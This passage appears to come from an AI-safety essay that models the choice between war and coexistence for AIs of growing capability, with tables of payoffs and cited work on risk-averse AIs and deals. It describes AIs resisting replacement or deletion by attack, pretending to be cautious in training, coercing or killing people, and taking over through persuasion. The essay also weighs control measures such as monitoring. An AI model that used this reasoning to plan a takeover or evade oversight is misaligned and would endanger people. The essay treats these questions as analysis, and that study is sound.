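When the balance of power shifts more slowly, the two sides have less to promise each other. Suppose that the 100 units arrive evenly over ten years, and that the humans' chance of winning falls from 70 to 20 percent in five yearly steps instead of one. The AI could then expect no more than 32 units from a war in any later year, so humans could get as much as 68 by waiting, compared with the 60 they would expect from attacking now. But if humans expected the AI to drive the hardest possible bargain next year, which would leave them only 54, they would still attack. Exchanging concessions in small instalments helps in a similar way because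 each side risks only one instalment at a time, but it does not protect against a sudden jump in the AI's abilities.

The AI could also pay in advance. In the original example, humans would be willing to wait if the AI gave them 22 units today on top of this year's income. The AI would need savings or a loan to do this, and a lender might doubt that it could collect a debt from an AI that could win a war.

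Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a stranger solution, in which a rising country keeps its trade barriers in place for a time so that a rival has less to gain by attacking. An AI might similarly withhold inventions. Suppose the future would be worth half as much without these inventions, and they would never be released after an attack. War now would be worth only 0.7 × 50 − 10 = 25 to humans. By waiting, they could get 5 units this year and up to 28 later, so they would keep the peace.

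This would waste only 5 units, compared with 20 in a war, but the AI would get nearly all the benefit. It would have at least 62 units instead of 20. Humans would have at most 33, instead of the 60 they could have expected from attacking an AI that held nothing back. The plan would also fail if people thought they could defeat this AI and build another to make the same inventions.

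## Comparing war and coexistence as AI grows more capable

A failure to bargain leads to war only if at least one side expects more from fighting than from peace. For the AI, this depends on its chance of winning, how much of the prize it could use afterwards, and how much peace is worth to it. All three change as the AI becomes more capable.

### A rule for each side

War is privately profitable for the AI if

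p × s × u × V − e − (1 − p) × l > Q

and for humans, with their own values for everything except p and s, if

(1 − p) × s × u × V − e − p × l > Q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The AI's chance of winning |
| V | What all the resources in dispute are worth to a side when they are intact and working |
| s | The share of those resources that survives the war |
| u | The share of the survivors that a side can still use without the other side |
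| e | What a side spends on fighting |
| l | What defeat takes from a side besides the resources in dispute |
| Q | What a side expects from coexistence |

The left-hand side of each party's rule is that party's payoff from war. Q is the best peaceful outcome a party expects to get, which may be far lower than the best one possible. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next month has a Q close to zero, even if the two could in theory have reached a better settlement.

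The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar framework, in which an AI compares its best "rogue" option with its best peaceful one. The comparison depends on how satisfied the AI would be with the peaceful option, how much it values what it would win by going rogue, how much it dislikes failing, and how much it dislikes the actions that going rogue would require, which Carlsmith calls inhibition. The rule above has no separate term for inhibition, but it can be counted as part of e.

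His example is an employee who could steal 10 million dollars by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to live in hiding under another name, so suppose the money would be worth only 4 million to her. Suppose also that she would pay 1 million to avoid lying and stealing, and that getting caught would be as bad as losing 2 million. The theft is then worth 0.5 × (4 − 1) − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 million dollars, and she will stay honest if her job is worth more than that. The dollar values other than the 10 million are illustrative, as are any numbers below without a named source.

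### The three stages

The table sets V at 100 units for each side, but the two sides' units measure different things. This is especially true in the last stage, where the AI's 100 units stand for everything it could ever reach and the humans' 100 stand for the Earth.

For humans, l stands for the deaths that defeat would bring. A value of 50 means people would give up half of everything to avoid those deaths. That is surely too low for a defeat that killed everyone, but this value affects only the humans' decision. The AI's rule contains no term for human deaths unless the AI cares about them.

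| Stage | Entry | AI | Humans | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent AI | Chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.7 | Assumed |
| | Share that survives | 0.8 | 0.8 | Sourced: Goldstein's example |
| | Share still usable | 0.1 | 0.95 | Assumed |
| | Effort | 5 | 5 | Assumed |
| | Further loss from defeat | 0 | 50 | Assumed |
| | War payoff | −2.6 | 33.2 | Calculated |
| | Coexistence | 10 | 90 | Assumed |
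| Self-sufficient AI | Chance of winning | 0.9 | 0.1 | Assumed |
| | Share that survives | 0.8 | 0.8 | Sourced: Goldstein's example |
| | Share still usable | 0.9 | 0.5 | AI sourced: Mohseni's example; humans assumed |
| | Effort | 5 | 5 | Assumed |
| | Further loss from defeat | 0 | 50 | Assumed |
| | War payoff | 59.8 | −46 | Calculated |
| | Coexistence | 50 | 50 | Assumed |
| Space-faring AI | Chance of winning | 1 | 0 | Assumed |
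| | Share that survives and is usable | 1 | No effect | Assumed |
| | Effort | One day's delay, or 6 × 10^-11 | 5 | Assumed; conversion sourced from Armstrong and Sandberg |
| | Further loss from defeat | 0 | 50 | Assumed |
| | War payoff | 100 − 6 × 10^-11 | −55 | Calculated |
| | Coexistence | 100 − 2 × 10^-9 | 100 | AI sourced: Christiano's guess of a month's delay; humans assumed |

None of the sourced entries is a measurement of a war with an AI. Goldstein and Mohseni chose their figures to illustrate models, and Christiano was guessing.

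### Why victory is worth little to a dependent AI

The dependent AI can expect to win 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.4 units and would spend 5 on the attempt. Even if it were certain to win, it would hold only 8 units, or 3 after subtracting the 5 it spent, because most of the captured machines would stop once nobody ran the power stations or replaced failed parts. It has 10 units in peace, so it does better not to fight. If it expected nothing from peace, it would attack only if its chance of winning were above 62.5 percent.

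An AI that depends on human workers could make victory more valuable by forcing people to keep working. If coerced workers kept half of the surviving equipment running, a guaranteed victory would be worth 35 units instead of 3. The AI therefore has more reason to control people than to kill them.

People would lose a great deal by starting an open war at this stage, since they expect 33.2 units from it and 90 from peace. A quick shutdown looks much better. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of success, destroys 2 percent of the resources and takes 1 unit of effort. It is then worth

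0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 − 0.05 × 50 = 84.9

People would gain from a shutdown if they expected coexistence to give them less than this. They might well expect less if they thought the AI would become self-sufficient, because it could then demand at least 59.8 units and leave them at most 40.2. A shift in power can therefore give people their strongest reason to attack at the stage when the AI has the least reason to attack them.

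### What would change a self-sufficient AI's decision

A self-sufficient AI expects 59.8 units from war. That is 9.8 more than it would get by keeping half of the resources, but 10.2 less than it would get from an agreement that gave it 70 units. Humans would also do much better under that agreement than in a war, since they would keep 30 units. But if a broken promise would leave the AI with nothing, it would prefer the agreement only if it thought humans were at least about 85 percent likely to keep their word, because 0.85 × 70 is about what it expects from war.

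The next table changes one input at a time and compares war with the present half share.

| Input | Value in the example | War stops being profitable for the AI if the input |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 90% | falls below 76% |
| Share of resources destroyed | 20% | rises above 32% |
| AI's dependence on people, 1 − u | 10% | rises above 24% |
| Effort | 5 units | rises above 14.8 units |
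| Further loss from defeat | None | rises above 98 units |
| Value of coexistence | 50 units | rises above 59.8 units |

Punishing a failed attack is the least effective of these changes. An AI that is 90 percent sure of winning sees only a 10 percent chance of being punished, so the penalty would have to be almost as large as everything in dispute. Adding 10 units to what the AI gets in peace would have the same effect. Penalties work better on a less confident AI, and at an 80 percent chance of winning, a penalty of 13 units would be enough.

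Small errors in several inputs can also reverse the answer. If the AI's chance of winning were 85 percent, the war destroyed 25 percent and the AI depended on people for 15 percent of its output, its war payoff would be 49.2 units, slightly less than its payoff in peace. Nobody can estimate these quantities to within 5 percentage points, so we can't use the rule to predict whether a particular self-sufficient AI would attack.

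In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that an AI that needs other AIs' help to take over will probably have to share power with them. If the AI in the example had to give an ally half of its winnings, its war payoff would fall from 59.8 units to 27.4. Having to share could by itself change whether the AI does better with war or coexistence.

### Two tiny losses

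The space-faring AI in the table delays its expansion by one day if it fights and by one month if it leaves humans alone. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the reachable universe, it would lose about 650 million stars in a day and about 20 billion in a month. The AI therefore gains about 19 billion stars by fighting, although both losses are far below a billionth of what it could reach.

The result reverses if the war takes a month and coexistence delays the AI by only a day. This could happen if fighting damaged the factories the AI needed for its first launches, and its industry was growing so fast that the resources people use hardly slowed it down. The AI would then lose 19 billion stars by fighting. In either case, the AI's enormous wealth doesn't determine which option is better, because both losses shrink together as a share of the total.

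A very small chance of defeat would outweigh either delay. Even if war saved the AI almost a month, it would be worth fighting only if the chance of losing everything were below about 1 in 54 billion. But coexistence has its own risks, since people might build a rival AI. If the chance of total loss were one in a million with war and half that with coexistence, the difference would matter about 26,000 times as much to the AI as a month's delay. A patient space-faring AI would therefore choose mainly by comparing the two risks and could almost ignore the resources people use.

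An impatient AI with a 5 percent discount rate would accept a much larger chance of defeat, up to about 1 in 250, to save almost a month.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting a takeover assumes an AI this powerful. If the AI is almost certain to win, the risk of failure gives it little reason to hold back. If it has many ways to win, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. It then needs only a slight preference for control to attempt a takeover.

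He illustrates how slight the preference can be with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that must make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that this plan makes sense only if the takeover requires almost no effort and carries almost no risk. A 1 percent chance that somebody would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip would make the plan much less appealing.

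### Shulman's analysis of rebellion

Most AIs that might threaten humanity would not be certain of success. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not count on it. Shulman argued that these drives, which come from computer scientist Steve Omohundro's account of instrumental convergence, are less dangerous in an uncertain AI because a lower chance of success gives it less motive to fight.

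He made the decision depend on how the AI values cooperation, successful aggression and failure. If these values are C, S and F, it rebels when

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and cooperation is worth 30. The AI will rebel if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If its chance is 20 percent, it will cooperate even though it would prefer to rule. If people raised the value of cooperation to 60, they could deter any AI with less than a 60 percent chance of success.

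Shulman suggested that if nobody can build reliably safe AIs, developers could build AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and that people could make believable commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubted that the second would work. He expected the AI's values to barely overlap with people's, and he didn't think people could bind themselves to share the future with it. If so, C is close to F, and even a weak AI has little to lose by rebelling. If C were 1 in the example, a chance of success above 1 percent would be enough to make rebelling worthwhile.

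Carlsmith argued in an earlier report that less capable systems have stronger reasons to cooperate and make do with what people give them. He compared them to most humans, who don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The comparison supports Shulman's point about weak AIs, but it also suggests that their restraint would disappear once power became easy to get. And it doesn't answer the commenter, because most people have lives they would not want to risk, while an AI awaiting deletion might have nothing comparable.

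### When a safe share beats a gamble

The share of resources an AI would need to stay peaceful depends on its attitude to risk. In the three-stage table, every unit of resources is equally valuable to the AI, so an AI with a 50 percent chance of winning everything would want at least half in exchange for peace. If each additional unit is worth less to it than the last, a much smaller share could be enough.

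In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, the AI will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 percent chance of the whole, but if making them all would take the whole universe, it will prefer the gamble. An AI that wanted far more copies than the universe could hold might risk everything on the slim chance that unknown physics would give it access to more resources. Salamon thought even this AI might be cautious, because doubling its resources would not double its chance of making such a discovery.

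The same reasoning changes the result for the self-sufficient AI. If it had no use for more than 20 units, the half share it already holds would satisfy it completely, while a war would give it a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing. It would keep the peace, even though war would give it more resources on average.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to have such preferences as a protection in case their goals turn out wrong. The proposed AI values a wealth of w dollars at

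1 − e^(−0.01 × w)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. This value rises quickly at first and can never exceed 1, so 1,000 dollars is worth almost as much to the AI as the universe.

Suppose that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that the AI thinks people are 51 percent likely to pay what they promise. It will cooperate for a payment x if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × x)) > 0.50

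which requires about 394 dollars. Spread over time at a 10 percent discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI with 10,000 times less aversion to risk would want about 3.94 million dollars, or roughly 1,000 dollars a day, which could still be less than its work was worth.

Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem. Forethought's example AI would choose a 51 percent chance of receiving 394 dollars over a 99 percent chance of stealing 10 dollars. If the 0.01 in the formula were 1, making the AI more risk-averse, it would steal the 10 dollars.

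Payment could also persuade an AI to do work that weakened its position, such as safety research. If the work lowered its chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent, an AI indifferent to risk would want almost 2 percent of the universe in return. Forethought's example AI would want about 2 dollars.

These bargains work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. An AI that was 90 percent sure of winning would accept about 294 dollars if it were 95 percent sure of being paid, but no sum would be enough if it were only 85 percent sure. Salamon described the same limit. Deals are useful with AIs of intermediate strength, because people don't need to bargain with a very weak AI, and a very strong one is more likely to escape than people are to keep their promise.

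Risk aversion can make war more attractive to an AI when peace is the riskier choice. If an AI thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning a war but only a 50 percent chance of surviving the next year under its owner, a cautious AI would have more reason to attack than a reckless one. The proposal therefore works only if the AI is reliably paid and has some protection from arbitrary deletion.

An AI that avoided all risk might also be of little use. An AI running a company worth trillions of dollars, or trying to negotiate a slowdown in AI development, would have to gamble with large sums. Forethought proposes paying such an AI the way hedge funds pay traders, whose bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's money even though they dislike risking their own.

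A more serious objection concerns AIs that care about something besides their pay. An AI that cared only about human welfare and hated risk might try to kill everyone to rule out an even worse future. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this is a danger and advise companies not to combine strong risk aversion with the unrestricted pursuit of welfare.

### How present models treat risk

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value a model would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent at the lowest stakes, around 10 dollars, and roughly 15 percent at 10 million dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol was indifferent to risk at 10 dollars and gave up about 8 percent at 10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to indifferent at all stakes. The researchers don't know why the larger models become more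 cautious as the stakes rise, but suggest the models may be copying a pattern in human behaviour.

This is far less caution than Forethought wants. An AI willing to give up 15 percent of its expected gain for certainty would still want about 42 percent of everything to forgo an even chance of winning it all. Caution might keep growing as the stakes rise above 10 million dollars, but a test at that scale can't show how a model would treat a chance to take over the world.

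Training has the same problem, since developers can offer only small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested whether caution that Qwen3 8B learned at low stakes would carry over to astronomically high ones. According to Forethought, it carried over substantially but imperfectly. That is encouraging, but Qwen3 8B is a small model incapable of a takeover, and it may not have treated the large gambles as real. A capable AI with ambitious goals could also pretend to be cautious during training.

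### When an attack is most likely

In the three-stage table, the AI does best to wait until it is self-sufficient. Suppose this takes five years and its owner has a 30 percent chance of replacing it each year. The AI then has only a 16.8 percent chance of lasting that long. At a 5 percent discount rate, a later war is still worth 0.168 × 59.8 / 1.05^5 = 7.9 units to it today, while an immediate attack is worth −2.6. If it could force people to keep half of the equipment running, an immediate attack would be worth 7 units, almost as much as waiting. Faster replacement or a more useful captive workforce would then lead the AI to attack earlier.

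An AI that expected almost nothing from peace might attack while it was still likely to fail. Failed attempts could warn governments, and training AIs to be cautious would make these warnings rarer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one participant argued against relying on such warnings, because an AI would probably need a better than 1 percent chance of success before it tried, and people who waited for a warning would be accepting at least that much risk. Only an attempt that got quite far would convince other countries, and such an attempt would have a higher chance of success. Cautious AIs might provide evidence of the danger more safely, because people could pay them to reveal their real goals.

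### What an attacker would spare

A self-sufficient AI has nearly as much reason to preserve the resources it would win as to improve its chance of winning. An attack with an 80 percent chance of success that destroyed 10 percent of the resources would be as good for it as one with a 90 percent chance that destroyed 20 percent. It would therefore tend to avoid damaging chip factories and power stations, which take years to replace, and instead target the people and systems that control them. A space-faring AI could be less careful about damage on Earth once it had factories elsewhere.

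The stage also affects when people would die. An AI that still depends on human labour would lose workers by killing people. If forced labour kept 80 percent of the surviving equipment in use, an attack with a 30 percent chance of success would bring in 19.2 units before subtracting effort. If mass killing doubled the chance of success but left only 10 percent of the equipment usable, the attack would bring in 4.8 units.

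A self-sufficient AI would have no such reason for restraint. If killing people raised its chance of winning from 90 to 95 percent, its expected payoff would rise by 3.6 units. It would lose nothing by their deaths unless it cared about them. Deaths in the fighting therefore seem most likely at this stage, when the AI no longer needs people but can't yet be sure of beating them.

A space-faring AI might win a war without killing anyone. People would then face the greater danger, from the heat of its industry or the loss of sunlight. The prospect of losses in a war would not protect people from this, because the war would already be over.

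### Raising the value of peace and the cost of war

Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what an AI wants from shaping the options it has. He thinks researchers focus too much on extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with unlimited power. Societies prevent crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult, and he expects a similar mix to matter for AI.

Three modest measures could together remove the 9.8 units that the self-sufficient AI in the example gains from war. Monitoring that lowered its chance of winning by 5 percentage points would remove 3.6. Keeping some essential repairs under human control, so that the AI depended on people for another 5 percent of its output, would remove a further 3.4. Giving it 3 more units in peace would remove the rest. Threatening to replace it sooner would have the opposite effect, because it would make peace less valuable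 to the AI.

An AI can use the payment it receives to become stronger. If 10 extra units raised the AI's chance of winning from 90 to 95 percent, its war payoff would rise by 3.6, so the payment would reduce its motive for war by only 6.4. Delaying some of the payment would limit this effect, but the AI would have to trust people for longer.

Forethought suggests that companies build this trust by paying AIs now, setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and never making false offers through certain channels. A strong obstacle is that developers control almost everything an AI sees, so it can't easily check whether an offer or the record of past payments is genuine. Keeping payments small helps because people then have little to gain by breaking their word. But an AI that would accept only a large share of the future could reasonably remain suspicious.

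### Control without a fight

Some routes to power avoid the costs of war. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a commenter imagined AIs spreading an ideology so persuasive that people agreed to starve to let the robot economy grow. He also imagined AIs persuading politicians to legalise heat pollution, then covering the ocean floor with factories until the seas boiled. Barnett replied that he would call the second case violent, but conceded that his argument about the cost of war doesn't address a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily.

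An AI that gains control this way destroys nothing and uses no resources on fighting. If it were self-sufficient and could use 90 percent of the resources without people, it would end up with 90 units, compared with 59.8 from war. It might do better still if people kept working for it. The waste of war therefore gives the AI a reason to prefer this route, but doesn't give it a reason to settle for less than full control.

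The cost of war might then restrain people instead. Suppose AIs hold 10 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows 30 percent a year while people's grows 3 percent. The AIs would hold 90 percent after about 19 years. People would still get richer every year, and their share would never fall by more than 6 percentage points in a year. A war that destroyed a fifth of everything would look worse to them than waiting one more year, but their chance of winning would shrink as they waited.
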